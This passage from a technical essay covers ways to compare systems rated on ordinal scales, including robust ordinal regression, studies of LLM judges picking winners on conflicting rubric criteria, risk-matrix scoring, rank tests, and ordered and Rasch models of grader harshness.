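The earlier formula for the difference in means still works, but each gap now includes the weight of its criterion, and the gaps across all criteria add up to 1. So one system's mean is at least as high as the other's under every choice of values and weights only if its cut-off shares are at least as high at every cut-off on every criterion. The example has 16 such cut-offs.

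The model also assumes that the criteria don't interact, so making an answer clearer must add the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. This assumption can fail, since a clear explanation of a wrong answer may mislead more people than a muddled one.

### Necessary and possible preference

People often find it hard to state weights but easy to compare examples. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, turn such comparisons into limits on the unset numbers. Their approach belongs to what decision analysts now call robust ordinal regression. The decision maker compares a few options, and the analyst keeps every set of category values that agrees with those comparisons. For any other two options *a* and *b*, the analyst can then draw one of two conclusions:

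- *a* is *necessarily* preferred to *b* if its total is at least as high under every remaining set of values.
- *a* is *possibly* preferred to *b* if its total is at least as high under at least one of them.

Both definitions allow ties. If the decision maker hasn't compared anything, necessary preference is the same as dominance, which means *a* is at least as good as *b* on every criterion. Each comparison can only remove sets of values, so necessary preferences accumulate and possible ones disappear.

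Suppose an answer is rated wrong, partly right or right on one criterion, and unclear, passable or clear on another. "Right" has the value *w* and "clear" has the value 1 − *w*. "Partly right" has the value *p* and "passable" has the value *q*. Because the categories are ordered, *p* must lie between 0 and *w*, and *q* between 0 and 1 − *w*.

Suppose a user of the answers makes two comparisons:

- A partly right, unclear answer is at least as good as a wrong, passable one, so *p* ≥ *q*.
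- A right, passable answer is at least as good as a partly right, clear one, so *w* + *q* ≥ *p* + 1 − *w*.

Adding the two inequalities cancels *p* and *q* and leaves *w* ≥ 1 − *w*, so a right but unclear answer is at least as good as a clear but wrong one. The user never compared those two answers. The conclusion follows because the model adds up the criteria, and it doesn't follow from dominance or from chaining the two comparisons.

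The comparisons narrow some ranges but not others:

| Difference in total | Formula | Range with no comparisons | Range with both comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and unclear, minus wrong and clear | 2*w* − 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Right and unclear, minus partly right and clear | 2*w* − 1 − *p* | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Right and passable, minus partly right and unclear | *w* + *q* − *p* | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

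Dominance settles the last row, so no comparison was necessary. The middle row is still undecided. Its lower end comes from setting *w*, *p* and *q* all to 0.5, which makes "partly right" worth as much as "right". A user who finds that absurd can tell the analyst, who can add another limit to rule it out.

An analyst can work out the ranges by hand when there are three unknowns. For larger problems, Greco and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum when the limits on its terms are also simple sums. For each pair of options *a* and *b*, the analyst solves one linear program to find the smallest possible value of *a*'s total minus *b*'s, and another to find the largest. Option *a* is necessarily preferred if the smallest value is 0 or more, and possibly preferred if the largest value is 0 or more. The method treats each category's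 value, with the weight already included, as one unknown. If the weights and middle values were separate unknowns, the totals would contain their products, and the programs would no longer be linear.

Sometimes no set of values agrees with everything the decision maker has said. Greco and colleagues list possible reasons: a mistake, an unstable preference, a missing criterion, or preferences that can't be represented by adding values across criteria. The analyst can allow a small total error, or look for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would resolve the conflict and ask the decision maker to reconsider them.

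### Language models that choose a winner without stated weights

Many developers have an LLM judge combine the ratings. The judge reads two answers and a list of criteria, then names the better answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges name winners that their instructions don't support.

For this purpose they built TradeoffBench, a set of 700 simple tasks such as additions and unit conversions. Each response passes or fails five criteria: a correct answer, two required facts, the right format, a word limit and a required word. A program checks every response, so the researchers know which criteria it meets. Because every criterion is pass/fail, there are no middle values, and only the weights are left to choose. In one pair of responses, both correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but one omits a required fact and the other is too long.

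The benchmark has 4,200 pairs. In 2,566 of them one response dominates, and in 289 the two are equal. The remaining 1,345 are conflicts, in which each response is better on at least one criterion.

In the main test, the models saw only a list showing, for each of five criteria, which response was ahead or that the two were level. They didn't see the responses themselves. The instructions told them to name a winner only if it dominated, to mark every conflict as underdetermined, and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes. The test therefore measures whether a model can follow a stated rule when it already has all the facts.

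Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every case of dominance and equality correctly. On the conflicts they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues then swapped the two responses and ran the test again:

| Model | Conflicts with a winner, original order | Same response chosen in both orders | First-listed response chosen in both orders |
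|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 | 766 |

GLM-4-9B mostly chose whichever response came first, so its 81%, the highest figure, largely reflects position bias rather than an implicit weighting of the criteria. The verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped are better evidence of an unstated trade-off. There were 577 of them across the models, and every one went to the response that won more criteria. Equal weights would produce this result, although the instructions had explicitly ruled out a majority vote.

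Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 243 possible lists of five entries, in both orders and three formats. With reasoning, the models wrongly named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts and got all 3,402 other judgements right. Without reasoning, the results varied with the format. Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts when the entries were words, 28% when they were signed numbers and 8% when they were rows of a table.

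Judging becomes harder when a model has to read the responses as well as apply the rule. Pan and colleagues gave three models with reasoning enabled 200 conflicts, each in both orders. Under the explicit rule, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 of the 400 cases, Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and GPT-6.1-sol, a hosted frontier model, in none.

GPT-6.1-sol behaved differently when the instructions asked for an overall assessment and left the trade-offs open, naming a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts. In 52 of these it gave a reason for putting some criteria ahead of others, and in 5 its wording was ambiguous. In the other 119, or 29.8% of all the conflicts, it gave none. The instructions hadn't forbidden naming a winner, but without a stated reason a reader can't tell which weights produced the verdict.

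The verdicts suggest that the model counted how many criteria each response won. It named a winner in 5% of cases when the score was one to one, 66% when it was two to one, and 96% when it was four to one. It never chose the response that had won fewer criteria. Counting gives every criterion equal weight, which may be a poor choice for this rubric because it makes a missing required word as serious as a wrong answer.

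These tasks are artificial, and the instructions for the two conditions also differed in whether the model could explain itself. On more realistic questions with open trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 conflicts and gave a reason in 29 of them. It omitted the reason less often there than in the artificial tasks, but the sample is small.

### How much limits on the weights can decide

An analyst who doesn't want to set exact weights can give a range for each. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a collection of comparisons in which people judged two AI models on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The criteria are task performance, communication style, the flow of the interaction, and trust and safety. On each criterion, either one model wins or the two tie.

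Of the 30,425 comparisons they evaluated, 78.0% have a winner by dominance alone. They then required every weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. If three criteria favour one model and the fourth, with weight *w*, favours the other, the first model's lead is:

(1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*

This lead is at least 0.2 when *w* is no more than 0.4, so the limits are enough to decide every three-to-one conflict. They are not enough when two criteria favour one model, one favours the other and the models tie on the fourth, because the smallest lead is then 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.

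Adding the limits raised the share of decided comparisons from 78.0% to 80.5%. Excluding comparisons that the person called a tie, the newly decided pairs disagreed with the person's overall choice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for pairs decided by dominance.

What matters most is the lowest weight that the analyst permits. As this minimum rises, the set of decided comparisons changes only at two points:

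| Lowest permitted weight | Pairs newly decided | Total share decided | Disagreement among newly decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1/6 | Dominance only | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Above 1/6, up to 1/5 | Three criteria against one | 80.5% | 3.9% |
| Above 1/5, up to 1/4 | Two against one, with one level | 87.8% | 13.1% |

These points work like break-even values. Two analysts who set the minimum at 0.17 and 0.2 will reach the same verdict on every pair. With a minimum of 1/4, all four weights are equal, and the remaining 12% of comparisons are ties.

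The limits on the weights can also differ between criteria. Pan and colleagues tried a version that let the weight of trust and safety rise to 0.55, while no other weight could exceed 0.4. If a model wins the other three criteria but loses on safety, its lead can then fall to 1 − 2 × 0.55, or −0.1, so the comparison stays undecided. This applied to 238 comparisons. The share decided fell to 79.7%, and the number of disagreements with people fell from 224 to 210. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to wrongly prefer a less safe model, which the overall error rate doesn't measure.

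### When the rule is right but the verdict is wrong

Even when every permitted weighting of the ratings gives the same verdict, a particular person may disagree with it. Pan and colleagues measured this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference.

An answer won only if it dominated on the three criteria. When this rule was applied to a rater's own criterion judgements, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). With the average of the other three raters' judgements instead, it contradicted that preference in 780 of the same cases (28.8%). Using a single other rater's judgements gave almost the same result on a slightly smaller set of cases, so averaging didn't cause the increase.

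The rule and the overall preferences were the same each time, so the increase came from people disagreeing about how the answers performed on each criterion. The 0.6% may make raters look more consistent than they are, because someone who has already decided which answer is better overall may adjust their criterion judgements to match.

People also weigh the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues found 73 pairs on which all four raters agreed about which answer, if either, was better on each criterion. The criteria conflicted in 23 of these pairs, and in 7 of those 23 some raters preferred one answer overall while others preferred the other. This never happened in the 50 pairs without a conflict. The sample is small, but these cases show that raters can agree on every criterion and still disagree on the verdict.

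LLM judges can also differ from human raters on the individual criteria. Pan and colleagues gave the 23 conflicts to four models with reasoning enabled and told them to name a winner only when one answer dominated the other. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid responses, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Both models were following the rule, because in those cases they had judged one answer to be at least as good on every criterion, while the human raters saw advantages on both sides. Telling a judge how to combine the criteria doesn't correct this disagreement.

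MultiPref can also be used to test Greco and colleagues' proposal to learn weights from comparisons. For each of 80 raters, Pan and colleagues took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, and kept the weights that agreed with the rater's overall choices. For two raters, no weights agreed with all the choices. Limiting the weights in this way decided 110 more of the 4,847 later comparisons than dominance did. The rater had a preference in 106 of these, and the new verdict contradicted it in 16 (15%).

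That is a high error rate for a small gain, but the test was demanding. Four choices give little information about a person's weights, and some raters had made fewer. The method also spaced the five possible answers on each criterion equally, so some of the errors may come from those values rather than the weights. Doubling the limit to eight comparisons per rater didn't help. No weights fitted four raters' choices, and the error rate was about 17%.

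### Benchmarks that mix ordinal and numerical measures

Some evaluations combine an ordinal rating with a numerical measurement. An engineer choosing between classifiers (programs that sort items into classes, such as spam and not spam) may have a percentage for accuracy but only "low", "medium" or "high" for how easily people can interpret the results. Treating both as ordinal discards information about accuracy, but the engineer can't treat both as numerical without making up distances between "low", "medium" and "high".

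*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses the size of a difference between results only for measures where that size has a meaning. Two orderings represent what the analyst knows. The first ranks one result above another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The second ranks some of the differences between results, based on the measures where their size is meaningful. The analyst then considers every way of assigning results values from 0 to 1 that respects both orderings. One classifier dominates another if its average value over the data sets is at least as high under every such assignment.

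Suppose two classifiers are equally easy to interpret, and they have these accuracies on two data sets:

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 60% | 90% |
| Classifier Y | 70% | 75% |

If only the order of the accuracies counts, neither classifier dominates. Someone who needs at least 65% would choose Y, and someone who needs at least 80% would choose X. But if a larger difference in accuracy is worth more than a smaller one, X's lead of 15 points outweighs its deficit of 10 under every permitted set of values. If Y were easier to interpret than X, the result would again depend on the values chosen, because the value of moving from "medium" to "high" interpretability isn't fixed.

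Jansen and colleagues prefer this to averaging the measures into one number, because the choice of averaging method can strongly influence the ranking. Their method also makes weaker assumptions than the additive model. It gives a value to each complete set of results, so the value of higher accuracy can depend on how interpretable the classifier is. These weaker assumptions leave more pairs undecided.

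The analyst can reduce that number by requiring every strict improvement to be worth at least a threshold, δ. This excludes valuations that almost ignore a measure. The threshold has a similar effect to a minimum weight and needs justification for the same reason.

The check for dominance again uses linear programs. A benchmark contains only some of the data sets on which people might use a classifier, so Jansen and colleagues add a permutation test. The test randomly reassigns the results between the two classifiers many times to show how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

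### Multiplying likelihood by severity

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of a likelihood rating and a severity rating. Organisations often calculate the priority by numbering the categories and multiplying the two numbers. Unlike sums, these products can rank the combinations differently if the analyst numbers the categories from 0 instead of 1.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, shows several common codings for the same five categories, including 0 to 4 and 1 to 5. The choice between these two can reverse a ranking:

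| Risk | Product with codes 0 to 4 | Product with codes 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low likelihood, very high severity | 0 × 4 = 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Low likelihood, low severity | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Adding 1 to every code moves the rare disaster from below the minor risk to above it. This happens because adding 1 to the codes raises some products more than others:

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) = *ab* + *a* + *b* + 1

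The increase depends on *a* + *b*, so it is larger for the risk whose codes have the larger sum.

The problem remains even when no category is coded 0. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers rate a fault's severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by other ratings, such as how often the fault occurs. Two faults might differ only in these two ratings, with occurrence 1 and severity 10 for the first, and occurrence 3 and severity 4 for the second. The products are 10 and 12, so the second ranks higher. If the same categories were coded from 2 to 11, the products would be 22 and 20, and the first would rank higher.

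If all the codes are positive, a product is an additive model in disguise, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Multiplying the codes gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. After rescaling the ends to 0 and 1, the codes correspond to these values:

| Codes that are multiplied | Equivalent values that are added |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0.43, 0.68, 0.86, 1 |
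| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 0.37, 0.63, 0.83, 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

An organisation that multiplies the codes 1 to 5 has therefore chosen values with a large first gap and small later ones, probably without meaning to. Adding 1 to each code changes those values, so it can change the order of two risks. The results for the additive model apply here too. One risk ranks at least as high as another under every choice of positive codes only if it is at least as likely and at least as severe.

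Adding codes makes sense when the scales are logarithmic and each step on both multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, such as ten. The sums then rank risks in the same order as multiplying the quantities would. The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. But the standard's descriptions are too vague to show that the steps are equal. For example, its second exposure category means "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the third means once a month or more for an average driver.

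### Cox's criticism of risk matrices and a reply

The best-known criticism of these tables is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). National and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. According to *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), many people believe that a matrix's categories reflect an underlying numerical ranking of the risks.

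Cox set three conditions that a matrix should meet if that belief is to be justified. Krisper summarises them as follows:

- Every risk in the highest priority class should be greater than every risk in the lowest.
- A small change in likelihood or severity should not move a risk directly from the lowest class to the highest.
- Risks in the same class should be of about the same size.

If the analyst divides both scales into equal ranges and uses three priority classes, only one arrangement of a 3-by-3 or 4-by-4 matrix meets these conditions, and only two arrangements of a 5-by-5 matrix do. Even these arrangements cannot be fully consistent with the numerical risks, because each cell covers a range of likelihoods and severities.

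Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses the American military standard MIL-STD-882C. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The first fault gets a medium priority because its severity is negligible, and the second gets a high priority because its severity is marginal or critical. But the first fault spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

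No choice of codes can correct this ranking, because the ten-pound spill has the same frequency rating and a higher severity rating. The error arises because the top frequency category covers both weekly and hourly events.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent events tend to be milder. Many hazards follow this pattern. For example, small spills are far more common than large ones.

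Defenders of risk matrices emphasise what happens when people use them. Julian Talbot (2018) writes that they encourage discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, keep workshops on track, and draw decision makers' attention to the highest-priority risks. Talbot accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Talbot also agrees that most of the findings of critics such as Cox are valid within their scope, but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information that goes into it doesn't reflect real use.

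This is a reasonable defence of the matrix as a way to organise a meeting. A team discussing the two leaks would probably notice that the small one loses more fuel in total. But the team would be using information about quantities to correct the matrix, and the defence doesn't justify trusting a ranking based on multiplied ratings when nobody has that information. Krisper recommends replacing the ratings with estimated probabilities and losses, along with their uncertainty. Multiplying those gives an expected loss, which has a true zero, so the order of two risks no longer depends on how someone numbered the categories.

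## Can medians, rank comparisons or statistical models avoid the choice?

Stevens held that analysts should summarise ordinal ratings with medians and percentiles, and keep means for interval scales. The psychometrician Frederic Lord replied in 1953 with a story about the numbers on football shirts, which are only labels. In the story, a team complains that its numbers are too low, and a statistician averages them to check whether they could be a random draw. When someone objects that such numbers can't be averaged, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" (quoted in Moffat).

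Lord was right that any list of numbers has a mean, and that a test can show that one team's shirt numbers are lower than chance would produce. But that conclusion is about how someone handed out the shirts, not about the players, whereas people who average ratings usually want to learn about the thing that was rated.

Ferrante and colleagues therefore judge the claim instead of the calculation. They call a claim meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change of numbers that the scale permits. Their example uses five bottles of sparkling wine from each of two wineries, classified by the European Union's sweetness classes. They code each class in two ways, first as its upper sugar limit and then as the square of that limit.

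| Winery | Bottles, from driest to sweetest | Mean, first codes | Mean, squared codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 extra brut, 1 brut, 1 extra dry, 1 sec | 14.6 | 305.8 |
| Y | 3 pas dosé, 1 brut, 1 demi-sec | 14.2 | 534.2 |

Both sets of codes keep the classes in order, but they give opposite answers about which winery makes the sweeter wine on average. This can happen because neither winery dominates the other. When one does dominate, the claim that its mean is at least as high passes the test even on an ordinal scale, so the test is less restrictive than Stevens's ban.

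### The dispute over search-engine measures

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, are having the same argument about their measures. One measure, reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and 0 if no result is relevant.

Ferrante and colleagues proposed spacing the values of such measures evenly. They sorted all the values that a measure can take for result lists of a given length, then replaced each value with its position in that order. They tried this on three standard collections, each with 50 searches and between 72 and 129 entries from competing systems. They used Kendall's τ to compare the systems' rankings before and after this change. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

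| Measure | τ with 5 results per search | τ with 30 results per search |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (the share of results that are relevant) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank-biased precision (each place earns 0.3 times as much as the one above) | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.80 |

Precision already has evenly spaced values, so nothing changed. For reciprocal rank, the lowest figure corresponds to about one pair of systems in six swapping places. Across the measures and significance tests examined, even spacing changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly. Not all of the reported changes come from spacing, because some measures, such as recall, also divide by the number of relevant documents, which varies from search to search.

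Moffat objects that an interval scale does not need evenly spaced values. It only needs equal differences to mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Salaries meet this requirement even if they rise by $50 at one promotion and $100 at the next. Suppose a search company found that its users would pay one cent for a page whose first result was relevant, half a cent if the first relevant result came second, and a third of a cent if it came third. For those users, reciprocal rank would measure usefulness in cents, and the company could average it. With evenly spaced values, a drop from 1st to 2nd place would count as no worse than a drop from 99th to 100th, which Moffat doubts any user would accept.

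In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr answer that Moffat misunderstands interval scales. In the formal theory, a researcher must establish equal steps in the thing measured before using numbers to represent them. They add that Moffat ignores their main concern, whether conclusions still hold after a permitted change of numbers.

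Each side has identified a gap in the other's case. Moffat's survey is hypothetical, so it shows what would justify reciprocal rank but doesn't provide that justification. Equal spacing also lacks a justification. The numbers are equally spaced only because they were defined that way, and the size of each step depends on where the researcher cuts off the list. Dropping from first to second place lowers the score by a tenth of the scale with ten results and by a thirtieth with thirty. The 25% figure is good evidence that conclusions depend on the scoring, but it can't show that the equally spaced version is the right one.

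### Medians and single cut-offs

The median depends only on the order of the categories, so no admissible scoring with distinct values can change which category it falls in. On a short scale, though, it gives little information. Moffat calls it a blunt tool when there are few classes. Systems B and C from the earlier example both have a median of "partly done", although C dominates B. System A fails exactly 50 of its 100 tasks, so "failed" and "partly done" are both medians, and one more success or failure would leave only one of them.

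Comparing medians can also mean treating partial work as nearly worthless. Suppose one system completes 51 tasks and fails 49, while another completes 49 and partly completes 51. The first system has the higher median because its median is "done" and the second's is "partly done". But the first has the higher mean only if a partly done task is worth less than 4% of a done one. Few users would value partial work so little, and an analyst who reports medians may adopt that view without noticing.

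A single cut-off is easier to interpret because the result is a percentage. But it gives all categories on the same side the same value, so A leads B if only done tasks count and trails B if partly done tasks count too.

Collapsing the ratings into two groups is the right method when the decision itself has a threshold. If a company can use a software patch only when it passes every test, a patch that passes most of them is worth nothing to the company. Without such a reason, the analyst has chosen an extreme scoring, in which each middle category gets the lowest or highest value it could have.

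### Rank tests

The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test is the usual recommendation for comparing two groups of ordinal ratings. The analyst pools the ratings, ranks them from lowest to highest, and compares the groups' average ranks. Ratings in the same category tie, so each receives the average of the ranks that the category occupies. For A and B together:

| Category | Ratings | Ranks occupied | Average rank | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
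|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 80 | 1 to 80 | 40.5 | 0 |
| Partly done | 50 | 81 to 130 | 105.5 | 0.52 |
| Done | 70 | 131 to 200 | 165.5 | 1 |

Comparing average ranks is therefore the same as comparing means with a middle value of 0.52. The general formula, with *n* for the number of pooled ratings in each category, is:

*m* = (*n*<sub>failed</sub> + *n*<sub>partly</sub>) / (*n*<sub>failed</sub> + 2*n*<sub>partly</sub> + *n*<sub>done</sub>)

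This formula bases the middle value on the number of ratings in each category, not on what partial work is worth, so the value changes with the mix of tasks. Suppose the evaluators add 100 easy tasks that both systems complete. The pooled counts become 80, 50 and 270, and the middle value falls to 0.29. This is below the break-even value of 1/3 for A and B, so the rank comparison now favours A instead of B, although the two systems did equally well on every new task. With any fixed middle value, the extra tasks would have halved the difference in means without changing its direction.

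Rank scores also put rare categories close together, because the distance between two neighbouring categories is half their combined number of ratings. This helps explain why rank scores gave the highest *p*-value in the data on drinking and birth malformations, where few mothers drank heavily.

The test can be interpreted without assigning scores to the categories. If one rating is drawn at random from each system, B's is higher with probability 0.38, A's is higher with probability 0.31, and the two tie with probability 0.31. The test counts a tie as half a win for each side, so B's probability of winning is 0.38 + 0.155, or 0.535. An analyst who discards ties would report 0.55. The treatment of ties changes how large the lead looks but not which system is ahead, and ties are common on short scales.

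This probability answers a question about how often one system gets the higher rating. It ignores by how much, so a win of one category counts the same as a win of four. As a result, comparisons between several systems can go round in a circle. Take three systems with three ratings each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- P has ratings of 1, 4 and 4.
- Q has ratings of 3, 3 and 3.
- R has ratings of 2, 2 and 5.

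P beats Q in six of the nine possible pairings, Q beats R in six of nine, and R beats P in five of nine. No fixed scoring can produce such a circle, because means always fall into an order. (With equal spacing, all three have a mean of 3.)

When two systems attempt the same tasks, analysts often compare them task by task. The sign test counts the tasks on which each system did better, so it needs only the order of the categories. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the sizes of the differences. Ferrante and colleagues point out that this requires an interval scale, since an analyst can't tell whether a rise from 1 to 2 is larger than a rise from 4 to 5 without knowing the distances between categories.

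### Ordered logistic regression

Ordered logistic regression treats each rating as a coarse reading of an unobserved continuous quantity, the latent scale. Boundaries called cutpoints divide this scale into the categories. If an answer's predicted position is *φ*, and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the upper boundary of category *j*, the model is:

log [P(rating is *j* or lower) / P(rating is higher than *j*)] = *c*<sub>*j*</sub> − *φ*

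The analyst estimates the cutpoints from the ratings, along with the effect on *φ* of factors such as which system wrote the answer. Nobody has to number the categories, and the estimated cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the data can appear to supply the missing distances between categories.

Much of that spacing comes from the distribution that the analyst assumes for the latent scale. System E, from an earlier example, had 8, 24, 26, 22 and 20 ratings in its five categories. Three different distributions reproduce those numbers exactly, with different widths for the middle categories:

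| Assumed distribution | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 4 relative to category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (symmetric) | 1.69 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Extreme value, skewed left | 1.53 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Extreme value, skewed right | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

Category 4 is less than half as wide as category 2 under one assumption and wider under another. The lowest and highest categories have no finite width because they extend without limit. Ratings of several systems can help rule out some distribution shapes if the analyst assumes that the systems differ only in their position on the scale. But an analyst can always stretch the latent scale and the distribution together without changing any predicted rating, which is the basis of Bond and Lang's objection to happiness research.

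Standard ordered logistic regression, like the usual ordered probit model, assumes dominance because it uses one number for the difference between two systems at every cutpoint. The odds that B's rating is at least "partly done" are 2.3 times A's, but the odds that it is "done" are 0.64 times A's. The model replaces both with a single odds ratio of about 1.3 in B's favour. An analyst who reads only this ratio would conclude that the value given to the middle category is irrelevant, when it actually determines which system scores higher. Letting the effect differ between cutpoints avoids this error, and the analyst again has a separate difference at each cutpoint.

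### What estimated thresholds show about AI graders

These statistical models are still good at separating the quality of an answer from the harshness of its grader. Dubois and colleagues built their framework for this purpose in July 2025, using Bayesian regression, which combines the data with prior assumptions about each quantity. In their main example, a human expert and an automatic grader both score 100 answers from two language models on a scale from 1 to 10. A single regression estimates the difference between the graders and the difference between the language models. By its estimates, the automatic grader is harsher and one language model writes better answers.

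In another example, graders disagreed mostly because some were consistently stricter than others. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was below 0, which by itself would suggest that the scores were useless. Agreement rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness from the model's predictions. They simulated all of these data, so the examples show that the method can recover such patterns, but not how common the patterns are among real graders.

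They also use the cutpoints to inspect the grading scale. In their example, neighbouring cutpoints are 0.82 and 0.86 apart near the bottom of the scale, 1.82 apart in the upper middle, and 0.62 apart at the top. (Their table has ten cutpoints, although ten scores have only nine boundaries, so it isn't certain which distance belongs to which score.) They suggest the researcher might add categories where the distances are large.

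That is a reasonable use, but Dubois and colleagues note that a wide distance could mark an important threshold in quality, a gap in the rubric, or scores that graders are reluctant to give. The estimates also depend on the model's prior assumptions, which put most distances between about 0.6 and 1.4 and allow none below 0.3. With few ratings, the estimates will stay close to that range whatever scores the graders gave.

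Rasch models, which come from educational testing, place the objects, the questions and the raters on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. The comments came from a collection of 50,070 that 11,143 people had already rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for mass killing. For neighbouring answers *k* − 1 and *k*, the model is:

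log [P(answer *k*) / P(answer *k* − 1)] = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *θ* is the hatefulness of the comment, *δ* is how hard the question is to endorse, *α* is the rater's harshness, and *τ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the threshold for moving up to answer *k*. Higher answers mean more hateful, so a "harsh" rater here is less likely to call a comment hateful.

The thresholds should rise from each answer to the next. If they don't, some middle answer is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. The thresholds were in order on four questions but had no consistent order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models' ratings still agreed well with one another, with an alpha of 0.76 on the violence question, so high agreement isn't evidence that raters are using all the categories as the rubric intends.

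Raters also had trouble with some of these answers. In the collection, answers to eight of the ten questions had been merged, which left five questions with only two options. Merging answers gives them the same value. The thresholds can justify this as a description of how raters behave, since a category that nobody uses consistently carries little information, but they can't show that "agree" and "strongly agree" describe equally serious comments.

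Sachdeva and Boudol then compared a scale built only from the models' ratings with one built only from people's. The two scales put the comments in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the models' scale. For example, about 88% of both groups called a comment describing violence against disabled people violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of the models called it genocidal. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly harsher. The study covers a single, mostly English collection, so other rubrics may behave differently, but here the spacing depended on who rated the comments and how the questions were asked.

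Supporters of Rasch models argue that the results form an interval scale because stretching the scale unevenly would break the model's additive formula, so only the unit and the zero point can change. This is true as long as the analyst keeps that formula. The formula yields a log-odds scale, on which each unit multiplies the odds of a higher answer by about 2.7. Equal steps on that scale are equal changes in how readily raters choose a higher answer, but not necessarily in harm or usefulness.

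### Asking for the values

An analyst who needs to know what partial work is worth can ask the people who will use it. One way is to offer each user a choice between a partly done task for certain and a gamble in which the task is either done or fails. The chance of success at which the user has no preference is that user's middle value. It can differ from the value implied by the same user's answer when asked how many partly done tasks are worth one done task, because people who dislike risk will prefer the certain option and so appear to value partial work more highly.

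Comparing two systems doesn't require an exact value for a partly done task. The break-even value for A and B is 1/3, so each user only needs to say whether three partly done tasks are better than one done task. Users who say yes should choose B, and the others should choose A. Reporting how many users gave each answer is more informative than averaging their values, since the average may suit neither group.

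It matters who is asked to set the values for the categories. The people who wrote the rubric know what they meant by each category, but they may never have to finish a half-done task. Moffat expects different groups of search users to need different values, and describes experiments that show whose preferences a given measure matches by having people compare two pages of results side by side. Moffat also says that those in charge should settle the values before they see what conclusions follow. Conference chairs, for example, can defend their numbers for "weak accept" and "strong accept" if they chose them before looking at the papers' average scores.

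### Rewriting the categories in natural units

Raters can sometimes record a quantity instead of a category, and then the rubric doesn't need values for its categories. The wine classes, for example, have legal limits in grams of sugar per litre, so anyone who wants to know about sugar can rule out the squared codes. But the limits only show that winery X's five bottles average between 5.8 and 14.6 grams per litre, and winery Y's between 6.4 and 14.2. The class names alone can't show which average is higher, so settling the comparison would require measuring the sugar in each bottle.

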